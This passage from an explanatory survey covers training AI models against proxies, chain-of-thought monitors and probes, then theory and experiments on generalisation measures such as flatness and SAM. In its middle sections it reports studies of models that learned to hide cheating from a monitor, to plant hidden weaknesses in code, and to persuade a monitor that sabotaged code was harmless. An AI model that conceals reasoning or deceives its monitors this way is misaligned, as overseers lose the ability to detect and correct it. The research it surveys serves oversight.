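The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example, the base odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 10% = 9, so the odds after passing are even. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio but may raise the base odds, so whether it helps depends on the product of the two. If training lowers the likelihood ratio to 1, the test becomes uninformative, and training has to raise the share of aligned models above 50% to beat the held-out test in this example.

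The table compares the original example with two invented cases. In the first invented case, the test is easy to fake and training on it does little to improve alignment. In the second, the test is hard to fake early in training, when it can still help.

| | Test held out | Training on a test that is easy to fake | Training on a test that is hard to fake early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned before testing | 10% | 20% | 60% |
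| Aligned models that pass | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Misaligned models that pass | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Aligned among those that pass | 50% | 22% | 69% |
| Average runs until one passes | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The second case could arise if a model's values become harder to change as training goes on. Rewarding a weak model for good behaviour might then shape its values, while the same reward would teach a capable model with settled values to pretend. The reply suggests that a test may do a great deal of good early in training even if it is useless by the end.

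The cost of training also matters. Suppose developers can afford only one training run and deploy the model only if it passes the test. With the held-out test, they deploy an aligned model 9% of the time, a misaligned one 9% of the time, and nothing otherwise. If they train on the easily faked test, they deploy an aligned model 20% of the time and a misaligned one 72% of the time. Training on the test more than doubles the chance of deploying an aligned model but makes deploying a misaligned one eight times as likely. That tradeoff is terrible if a misaligned model could do irreversible harm, but it may be acceptable for a product whose faults are easy to correct.

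Training can make a test worse than useless. Suppose the proxy is the number of mistakes a model admits, with fewer counting as better. A mostly honest model with a few small faults would admit them and fail, while a dishonest one would deny everything and pass. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, so developers would do better to keep a model chosen at random than one that passed.

MacDermott's theorem also has a weak point. One of his readers pointed out that training ideas may succeed or fail together, because they come from the same research community, use similar data and rest on the same understanding of how models learn. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. Any single model still has a 10% chance of being aligned. But a developer who retries until a model passes the test will eventually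 get a pass in either world, so the chance that the passing model is aligned is also 10%, the same as if there had been no test.

The chance that the passing model is aligned does depend, however, on how many models failed before it. The chance is 50%, as before, if the first model passes, 10% after one failure and about 1% after two. Failures are rare in the easy world, so each one is evidence for the hard world. Developers should therefore count the models they discard and have less trust in the model that passes if the count is high. MacDermott replied that his argument matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but he doubts that every idea would work even if alignment is easy.

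The reply to MacDermott recommends that developers with a good test and some runs to spare use the test to identify and drop bad training ideas, instead of only looking for a single model that passes, because this makes better use of each failure.

### The dispute over which proxies belong in training

Much of the disagreement concerns tools for inspecting how a model arrives at its output. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that looks for such signs in the model's internal activity. Both measure intermediate properties, and developers could use either as a training signal or a test.

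The strictest position is that proxies should be used only for testing. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its method or on the tools they use to analyse that method. Otherwise, he says, the model learns to defeat the tools, and developers lose sight of its reasoning where they most need to see it.

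Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had given the underlying reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In the odds formula, better thoughts raise the base odds, and hidden bad ones lower the likelihood ratio. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger, although Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about the outcome. He also argues that held-out tests of behaviour can mislead, because a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive. The likelihood ratio could then be close to 1 even if no one had trained on the test.

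There is some evidence for the second effect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a language model on coding tasks while a monitor read its chain of thought and penalised signs of cheating, such as making the tests pass without writing the required function. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. But the monitor read only the reasoning, not the code edits. Josh Levy, commenting on the experiment, argues that this made concealment the easiest solution, because the model could keep cheating and change only what it wrote about it. If the monitor had also read the edits, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

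Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), rejects the idea that training on a model's internals should be a forbidden technique. He argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for the desired behaviour, so there is no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Which proxies are safe to train on is an empirical question that hasn't yet been answered. He also sees a possible benefit, because some goals may be much easier to specify through internals. For example, internals might show whether a model acted for the right reasons, or whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

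Nanda's account of when such training might work resembles Levy's. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss. If a model can do well on its task only by evading a probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If an acceptable method would also work, the probe only has to be harder to evade than that method is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement.

Nanda distinguishes methods by how much they damage later tests. If developers train against a fixed probe, they can probably train a new one afterwards and still detect what they are looking for. Retraining the probe every hundred steps pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that type, but he expects it would also make the method more effective at its immediate purpose. Methods also differ in whether the training algorithm can calculate exactly how each parameter affects the probe's score or only receives the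 score as a reward. Nanda considers the second less worrying. A commenter suspects the opposite, reasoning that exact information would defeat one particular probe while a reward might teach the model to avoid many.

The researcher Bronson Schoen replied that Nanda had missed the main point, which is having a held-out detector. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought and then the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad signs disappear, the obvious possibility is that they are now hidden in the internals, and developers have no deeper level left to check. Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, because AI companies tend to treat a useful method as safe until someone shows that it leads to concealment. A method that seemed to stop cheating would therefore probably go into use even if no one could check it independently.

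Nanda answered that "held out detector" covers many tools. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. He added that no one has yet shown that interpretability is a dependable test, and that he does not trust any existing lie detector. This weakens the case for protecting internals no matter what, since little is lost if an uninformative test stops working. His reply doesn't answer Schoen's concern, though, because developers who rely on the method need to know that some detector still works, not only that one might.

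*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that current models are fairly well aligned in most contexts and that they became so through training on proxies, such as human and AI judgements of their outputs. It therefore favours training on more proxies, provided that they are strong and diverse, while reserving others for evaluation. A reserved proxy is useful to the extent that it fails in different cases from the ones used in training, so adding monitors that all miss the same cases offers little extra protection.

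In support, the post cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained the model Sonnet 3.7 to plant hidden weaknesses in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the final code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated weaknesses. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. When the researchers trained against both monitors at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that read it. This is encouraging, but it shows only that training did not find a way around both monitors for one model, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Experiments with lie detectors also suggest that the outcome depends on the detector's accuracy.

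Kaufmann and colleagues predict when training on the chain of thought will make it harder to monitor. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. If the two conflict, the model should learn to conceal its reasoning. They conflict, for example, when cheating earns a high reward for the output but an honest account of it lowers the reward for the reasoning. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make reasoning harder to monitor. Rewarding a model for writing its reasoning in clear English would probably conflict much less with the output reward on most tasks.

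The post favors using detections to guide training instead of to penalize the model. A judge that catches a model cheating could describe the problem in general terms and derive a principle from it, and developers could then train the model to reason about that principle. This gives the model less incentive to hide the particular sign the judge noticed. But the judge still influences which model training produces, so its later verdicts remain less informative than those of a detector with no such influence.

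Several commenters objected to the post's suggestion that, with enough diversity, developers might safely train on every proxy they have. They argued that without a held-out test, no one could tell whether training had produced good behaviour or better concealment. The author replied that parents seldom avoid teaching their children something just so that they can test it later. The analogy supports training on many proxies, but parents also have held-out tests, because they see their children in countless situations they never prepared them for. The commenters seem right that developers should keep at least one good detector for testing only, since the effects of training on a proxy are so uncertain. Developers lose little by doing this if the remaining proxies are nearly as good for training.

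Researchers can partly measure whether a reserved detector is still trustworthy. A reader of the post suggested taking models known to misbehave, training them against one detection method, then measuring how much the misbehaviour declines and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains. These two measurements roughly correspond to the two factors in the odds formula.

Keeping a proxy out of training also takes careful engineering. The chain of thought is the obvious proxy to reserve for testing, and in January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers avoid training it to "look nice", other things being equal. But according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet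 4.6 to the system that supplied part of their reward, and one of these errors went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and describes how even this could do harm. If the model mentioned misaligned goals in one in a thousand of those attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals, even though only 0.0015% of all attempts would be affected. A general measure of how easy its reasoning is to monitor would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they think this scenario is unlikely.

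### A theory of held-out requirements

In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed aligned-PAC learning, a mathematical theory of using held-out proxies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for proving that a model trained on a sample will do nearly as well on new cases from the same distribution. Aligned-PAC learning applies the same idea to requirements, to study whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others it has never encountered.

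Each requirement is a proxy that consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. For a medical chatbot, one requirement might have a loss of 1 for a wrong dose and 0 for a right one, a distribution of questions about doses of children's medicines, and a threshold of 0.01. The chatbot meets this requirement if it gives the wrong dose for at most 1% of questions from that distribution.

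The theory then assumes a distribution T over requirements, which represents everything that developers want from the model. They draw some requirements from T for training and can draw new ones for testing. The goal is to make the model unlikely to violate a requirement drawn at random from T. Once the model meets the threshold for a requirement, reducing its loss on that requirement further doesn't help with this goal. In the driving example, smoother driving on ordinary roads therefore cannot make up for failures in hazardous situations.

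To measure how badly a model misses a requirement, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which its average loss exceeds the threshold and square it. The result is zero if the model meets the requirement. A chatbot that gets 31% of doses wrong when the threshold is 1% exceeds it by 0.3, so its violation is 0.09. The mis-alignment gap is then

gap = average violation over all requirements in T − average violation over the training requirements

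A large positive gap means success in training overstates how well the model does in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, because a model that fails equally badly everywhere has a gap of zero.

Developers can't compute the first average, since they can't test every requirement, but they can estimate it. They draw N fresh requirements from T, test the model on k fresh examples of each, and average the violations. They do the same for N random draws from the training requirements, again with fresh examples, and subtract. Theorem 1 gives values of N and k for which the estimated gap is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With square brackets for rounding up and ln for the natural logarithm, they are

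N = [8 ln(4/δ) / ε²] and k = [1/ε]

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Developers then need 3,506 fresh requirements, with 10 examples of each. They also need 3,506 draws of training requirements, which need not be new, with 10 examples for each draw. The total is 70,120 examples.

The proof splits the error in each average into two parts. One comes from which requirements happened to be drawn and shrinks as N grows. The other is a bias from judging each requirement on few examples. Suppose a model's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5. Its true violation is zero, but its average loss over ten examples will often be above 0.5 by chance. Averages above 0.5 count as violations, and those below count as zero rather than offsetting them, so the estimated violation is 0.0125 on average. Testing more examples per requirement would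 reduce this bias, but testing more requirements wouldn't. With the values in the theorem, each part of the error is at most 0.025, so each average is within 0.05 of the true value and their difference is within 0.1.

An error of 0.1 is rather coarse because the excesses are squared. A chatbot that met every training requirement but exceeded every other threshold by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish it from a perfect model. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

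Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that needs fewer examples for very precise estimates. It judges most requirements on one or two examples and estimates the bias from larger samples for a few others. The total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. However, with the large constants in their proof, the method needs about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple method only for errors below about 0.0015.

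Developers who only want to know whether a model is good enough can use a much smaller test, which accepts a model only if it passes every sampled requirement. Suppose a model misses more than 10% of the requirements in T by more than 0.1. If developers draw 60 fresh requirements and test 35 examples of each, for a total of 2,100 examples, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60 requirements. However, a good model may fail by bad luck, especially if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

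The 5% is the chance that a bad model passes, not the chance that a passing model is bad. That second chance depends on the base rate of bad models, as in MacDermott's example. If 90% of candidate models are bad, bad models pass 5% of the time, and good models always pass, then 31% of the models that pass are bad.

All these guarantees assume that the developers fix the model before drawing the test requirements. If they use the results to improve the model or to choose between several, they need new requirements for the next test or an analysis that accounts for the selection. The guarantees also require independent draws from T and losses between 0 and 1. They do not depend on the model's complexity or how the developers trained it, so they can be used for very large models.

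Training is harder to analyse than testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that repeatedly trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements it missed, and trains another. The final system picks one of these models at random each time someone uses it. They prove that this system meets all the training requirements on average, provided that a single model could meet them all with some margin and that each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result. But with 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem requires training more than 24,000 models. It also doesn't cover unseen requirements. The main question they leave open is how many training requirements a learner needs to do well on the rest of T.

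The most important assumption is that T represents the real goal. The guarantees cover only requirements drawn from T, so no test will cover a concern that T leaves out, however many requirements developers draw. If all the requirements for honesty use questions with known answers, a perfect score is little evidence of honesty when no one can check the answers. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements are no better than a few. How heavily T weights each requirement also matters, because a model can violate a vital requirement and still have a low average violation if T seldom produces it.

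Schoen's demand for a held-out detector is stricter than the theory of Aligned-PAC learning, in which the held-out requirements are new but come from the same distribution as the training requirements. Both sets can therefore share a blind spot. A detector of a different kind might reveal it, although no theorem establishes how likely that is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to write requirements and to look for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail. They acknowledge that the agent may have the same blind spots as the model it is meant to test, and that their theorems no longer apply if the agent adapts its requirements to the model's behaviour.

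## Experiments on measures that predict generalisation

A training loss cannot include cases nobody has seen, so researchers have long looked for a property that predicts how a network will do on new cases and can be measured from the trained network and its training data alone. Developers could then train for that property as well as for a low loss. Unlike the hinge loss, the candidate properties have no useful guarantee, so the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments.

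These experiments test how well measures predict the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new cases from the same distribution minus the error rate on the training examples. Modern networks often make no training errors, in which case the gap equals the error rate on new cases. These networks have enough parameters to memorise even random labels, so a perfect training score does little to predict the gap.

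### Norm, margin and flatness

Most candidates measure the size of a network's weights, the clarity of its answers, or the shape of the loss around it. (The weights are the parameters that multiply the inputs to each layer.)

A norm measures the size of a network's weights. The simplest is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. The path norm instead multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results. The reasoning behind norms is that small weights limit how complicated a function the network can compute.

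The margin measures how far the network's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. If the network gives a picture of a cat a score of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 3. A large margin suggests that the network would give the same answer for slightly different pictures.

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, means that the training loss rises steeply after a slight change to the weights. The loss as a function of the weights is slightly different on new data, so a network in a flat region should still have a low loss on them. Some measures of sharpness average over random changes to the weights, while others use the most harmful small change or the curvature of the loss.

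### Large comparisons

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison of such measures, testing over 40. They varied seven training choices, such as the network's depth, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), with three options for each. They trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

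They then checked, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher value of a measure also had the larger gap. The rank correlation is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair disagrees, and about 0 if the measure is no better than chance. The table gives some results, with the share of correctly ordered pairs each correlation implies.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
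|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, best version | 0.48 | 74% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 56% |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.07 | 54% |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | 23% |

The last result is striking because the measure comes from a theorem. The theorem uses each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch any input, to give an upper limit on the network's error rate. But this limit is typically far above 100%, so it can hold for every network even if the networks with higher limits have lower error rates.

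A good correlation can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based on a network's depth and otherwise random would score 0.36, almost the same as the path norm. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single training choice and averaged the results. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11, while the best version of sharpness scored 0.52. That version scored 0.82 when they varied depth and 0.76 when they varied the learning rate, but only 0.15 when they varied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

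Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that average results hide a measure's failures. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each experiment changed one setting, such as the depth from 2 layers to 3, and trained ten networks at each value. For each measure, there was at least one such change whose effect on generalisation it predicted in the wrong direction every time.

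How well the measures predicted the generalisation gap depended on what was changed. Most correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, although some norms grew with more data when the network was small. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One flatness measure did well when the depth went from 3 layers to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. When the width changed, only 328 of 4,000 experiments showed a difference in the gap clearly larger than noise.

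Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe standard, since any imperfect measure is likely to fail somewhere among thousands of experiments. A measure that is usually right could still help someone choose between similar networks. The standard makes more sense when the measure is used as a training target, because training on it can produce networks unlike the ones it worked on.

In *Position* (October 2025), Zhang and Louis reported that many measures are also fragile, meaning that they change greatly when the network's performance barely does. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. When they switched to Adam, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the data increased. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth of its previous value,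 the norm started at 100,000 or more and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases.

A measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which derives limits on error from how far training has moved the weights, was more stable. But it gave almost the same values for images of handwritten digits and clothing as for CIFAR-10 photographs, although networks make far more mistakes on the photographs.

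The choice of optimiser affects what a network learns, and Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should change when the network's predictions change. They object to measures that change even when the predictions stay the same. They proved that, for some common networks, a suitable training schedule can make the weights grow enormously while the network computes exactly the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then grow too.

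### Why no measure can work for all data

There is also a mathematical limit on how accurate such measures can be. Suppose a network has perfectly fitted the labels of 500 out of 1,000 possible images. If the labels of the other 500 all happen to match the network's answers, its error rate over the whole set is zero. If those labels are coin flips, its error rate is about 25%. The network and its training data are the same in both cases, so a measure calculated from them gives the same estimate in both. That estimate must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in at least one case.

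In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied networks that could fit any labels on at least twice as many examples as they were trained on. They proved that no estimate of such a network's error on new data, if based only on the training data and the trained network, can be reliably accurate to within one eighth for every training algorithm and every distribution of data. Knowing the algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem. Under certain conditions, if an algorithm learns some kinds of task well, there are other tasks for which nobody can estimate its error accurately from the training data.

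Gastpar and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that any particular measure fails for a particular algorithm and dataset, and that others may interpret the theorems differently. The labels of real photographs are not random, and a measure may work well on them. But it then depends on an assumption about the data or the algorithm, and they recommend stating that assumption openly. A test on held-out examples avoids the problem because it uses additional data.

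### Predicting generalisation and causing it

A measure can predict generalisation without affecting it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a correlation between a measure and the generalisation gap. A training choice might lower the measure, which in turn reduces the gap. Or the choice might lower each independently, in which case training to lower the measure in some other way would not reduce the gap.

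Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a distance as possible. It does this by finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With one feature and classes at +2 and −2, a weight of 0.5 is enough, but if the classes are at +0.1 and −0.1, the weight has to be 10. Large weights therefore indicate that the classes are close together and hard to separate, and a theorem puts an upper limit on the error rate that depends on the norm of the weights.

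But if someone multiplies all the weights by ten after training, every score keeps its sign, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. The norm is now ten times larger, so the theorem no longer gives a useful prediction. Dividing the weights by ten would shrink the norm without improving the classifier. The norm predicted the error only because of how the training method set the weights.

The natural way to test whether a measure has a causal effect on generalisation is to add it to the loss function and see whether generalisation improves. Jiang and colleagues warn that the results are hard to interpret. Generalisation may fail to improve even if the measure matters, either because the extra term makes the loss so difficult to minimise that training fails or because ordinary training already keeps the measure low. If generalisation does improve, the cause may be something else about the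 network that the extra term changed.

### Training for flatness

Researchers have tested flatness this way more than any other measure. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method, usually called SAM, that tries to minimise the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights:

minimise over w: the maximum of F(w + v) over all v of length at most r

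Here F is the training loss, w is the list of weights, v is a change to them, and r is the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the loss falls to zero at the bottom of two valleys, and at a distance d from the bottom it is 50d² in the narrow valley and d² in the wide one. Minimising the training loss alone favours neither valley. With r = 0.1, the highest loss within r of the bottom is 0.5 in the narrow valley and 0.01 in the wide one, so minimising SAM's objective favours the wide one.

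Finding the exact maximum at every step would be slow, so SAM approximates it. It calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a distance r in that direction. There it calculates the gradient again. It then goes back to the original weights and uses the new gradient for an ordinary training step:

new w = w − η∇F(w + r∇F(w)/‖∇F(w)‖)

Here ∇F is the gradient, ‖∇F(w)‖ is its length, and η is the learning rate. Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

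Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and training starts 0.02 from the bottom of each valley. In the narrow valley, ordinary gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step and stays there. SAM instead uses the much steeper gradient at 0.12, overshoots to −0.10, and then alternates between −0.10 and 0.10. In the wide valley, SAM settles to within about 0.001 of the bottom. Real losses have millions of dimensions, but the example shows why SAM has trouble staying in a narrow valley.

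Foret and colleagues found that SAM improved accuracy on several standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and set new records on some of them. It was also about as robust to wrong training labels as methods designed for that purpose. These results show that SAM often helps, but they don't establish that it does so by finding flatter minima.

### The same function with a different sharpness

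Three years before SAM, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed a basic problem with most definitions of flatness. Many networks use rectifier units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the sharpness enormously.

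Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for a positive input x. The correct output is x, so the squared error for x = 1 is (ab − 1)². Both a = b = 1 and a = 0.1, b = 10 give a loss of zero. Increasing a by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.01 in the first network but to 1 in the second, so the second minimum looks 100 times sharper. Rescaling the weights further can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's answers to new inputs. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey, concluded that different definitions of flatness can lead to very different results.

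One response is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. In the example, the curvature in the direction of a is 2b², and multiplying it by a² gives 2 for both networks. Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies this idea to a whole layer. A low value of relative flatness means a flat minimum, despite the measure's name.

Relative flatness is expensive to calculate for large networks, so researchers have used a simpler upper bound for the last layer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that this proxy has a similar problem to the one it was supposed to solve. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results to get a score for the class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores.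 The proxy is

(sum of squared weights) × (sum of squared features) × (1 − sum of squared probabilities)

Consider a network with two classes and a single feature whose value is 1.

| | Class weights (1, −1) | Class weights (10, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 and −1 | 10 and 8 |
| Probabilities | 88% and 12% | 88% and 12% |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 164 |
| Exact relative flatness | 0.42 | 0.42 |
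| Proxy | 0.42 | 34.4 |

Adding 9 to both weights doesn't change the prediction for any value of the feature, because both scores move by the same amount. But the proxy becomes 82 times larger, and adding a bigger number would make it larger still. Subtracting the average weight from each weight before calculating the proxy fixes this, turning (10, 8) back into (1, −1).

Opazo sets out three requirements for a flatness proxy:

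- If the proxy is supposed to be an upper bound, the exact quantity must never exceed it.
- Networks that compute the same function must get the same value.
- Training on the proxy must change the predictions of such networks in the same way.

The original proxy meets only the upper-bound requirement. It fails the training requirement because its formula multiplies the size of the weights by a term that depends on the probabilities. When the weights are larger, the same change in the probabilities affects the proxy more, so training pushes the predictions harder. Opazo proved that with three or more classes, adjusting the strength of the flatness term generally can't correct this. The centred version meets all three requirements for this kind of shift, although it was still about 100 times larger than the exact value in some trained networks.

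To test the effect, Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions and shifted the weights of one network in each pair so that its proxy was 100 times larger. After one training step with the original proxy, the predictions differed in every pair. In five pairs of full image classifiers, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With the centred proxy, the predictions stayed practically identical.

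The factor of 100 was a stress test. In ordinary training, the original proxy started only about 10% above the centred one, and the difference shrank over time. However, another standard way of writing the weights, which sets those of one class to zero, doubles the proxy on average.

Training can also exploit the defect. When Opazo rewarded image classifiers for a high value of the original proxy and limited only the centred one, the shared part of the weights grew out of control in all five runs. This raised the proxy's value without a corresponding change in what the networks did, because the shared part has no effect on any prediction.

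### Whether flatness matters for generalisation

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent experimental case for flatness in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They used grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new cases. This delay makes it possible to see which properties change at the same time as generalisation and which change earlier.

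In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. They tracked relative flatness and neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations of examples from the same class cluster tightly. The clustering began during memorisation, but relative flatness increased only around the time the networks began to generalise.

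Timing alone does not establish a cause, so Han and colleagues also intervened in training. Networks prevented from clustering generalised just as well, but penalising flatness delayed generalisation, even in image classifiers and language models that don't normally show grokking. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. They don't regard it as sufficient, because a flat network can still fail if the features it learned in training do not represent new cases well.

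But the penalty used the proxy that Opazo criticises, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the loss of flatness. In Opazo's longer experiments on CIFAR-10, the same kind of penalty reduced test accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the penalty and changed the optimiser settings as planned. But the penalty didn't consistently produce memorisation followed by delayed generalisation. Three of the five runs memorised the data without a large enough gap in test accuracy, and the other two had the gap without memorising. The results on modular addition were also inconclusive. It is therefore still unclear whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

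*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), reports results that point in the opposite direction. They trained image classifiers with several methods that usually improve generalisation. In each comparison, the networks started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. The table shows results averaged over ten runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones. The training accuracies are calculated from the reported test accuracies and the gaps between training and test accuracy.

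| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks performed worst, and SAM made networks both better and sharper by this measure. The sharper networks usually also had better-calibrated confidence and handled distorted images better. On a harder dataset, however, SAM alone did not reliably increase sharpness. Among networks trained without any of these methods, flatter ones still tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. A correlation can therefore hold among networks trained in one way but reverse when networks trained in different ways are compared.

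Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned. In a simple experiment, they trained small networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks became sharper but still classified every test point correctly. Random labels also made the networks sharper, in this case because the networks memorised them. Sharpness can therefore result from memorising noise or from correctly learning a fine distinction.

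Part of the difference in the table may simply reflect how much probability the networks assign to their answers on the training data. As those probabilities approach 1, the curvature of the training loss approaches zero. In the softmax example, multiplying the weights (1, −1) by five leaves the chosen class unchanged but reduces the exact relative flatness from 0.42 to less than 0.005. A network that has memorised its training data and assigns its answers probabilities very close to 1 will therefore look flat. Data augmentation makes memorising harder, which could explain much of the increase in sharpness. Jiang and colleagues limited this effect by stopping all their networks at about the same training loss, which may be one reason sharpness predicted generalisation so well in their study.

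*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) also confirms in theory that flatness doesn't guarantee generalisation, even for convex losses, on which training cannot get stuck. In a simplified version of its construction, there are 10 training examples and 1,024 features, each active in a random half of all cases. With 63% probability, at least one feature is inactive in all ten examples. A large weight on that feature doesn't increase the training loss but causes errors in about half of new cases. Small changes to the other weights don't affect the loss either, so this minimum is perfectly flat. It is flat because the training data contain no information about the weight that causes the errors. The same problem has a sharp minimum that is optimal on new cases.

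Schliserman and colleagues also proved that SAM can end up at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, and that it can generalise badly on problems where ordinary gradient descent does as well as possible. These are worst cases that require carefully chosen losses and settings and far more parameters than training examples. They rule out a general guarantee but do not show how SAM will perform on real images.

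SAM may therefore work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Mason-Williams and colleagues point out that its objective concerns only a small neighbourhood of the weights, so it could make a network robust in the directions that matter while other measures of sharpness rise. Whatever the explanation, developers can justify using SAM by the held-out accuracy of the networks it trains, but they have much less reason to accept a flatness score in place of a held-out test.

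Researchers are still looking for a better definition. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, proposed measuring how unevenly the curvature is spread across directions. Rescaling the layers, as in Dinh and colleagues' argument, doesn't change this measure. They report that it correlates strongly with generalisation, and that training for a version of it works much better than conventional SAM. But multiplying the curvature in every direction by 1,000 would also leave the measure unchanged, even though the loss would rise 1,000 times faster. If their results hold up, the property that predicts generalisation is quite different from the one originally proposed, a loss that barely rises when the weights change.

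## Experiments on training for data that differ from the training set

The studies of norms, margins and flatness tested networks on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. A network can do well on such a test and still fail under distribution shift.

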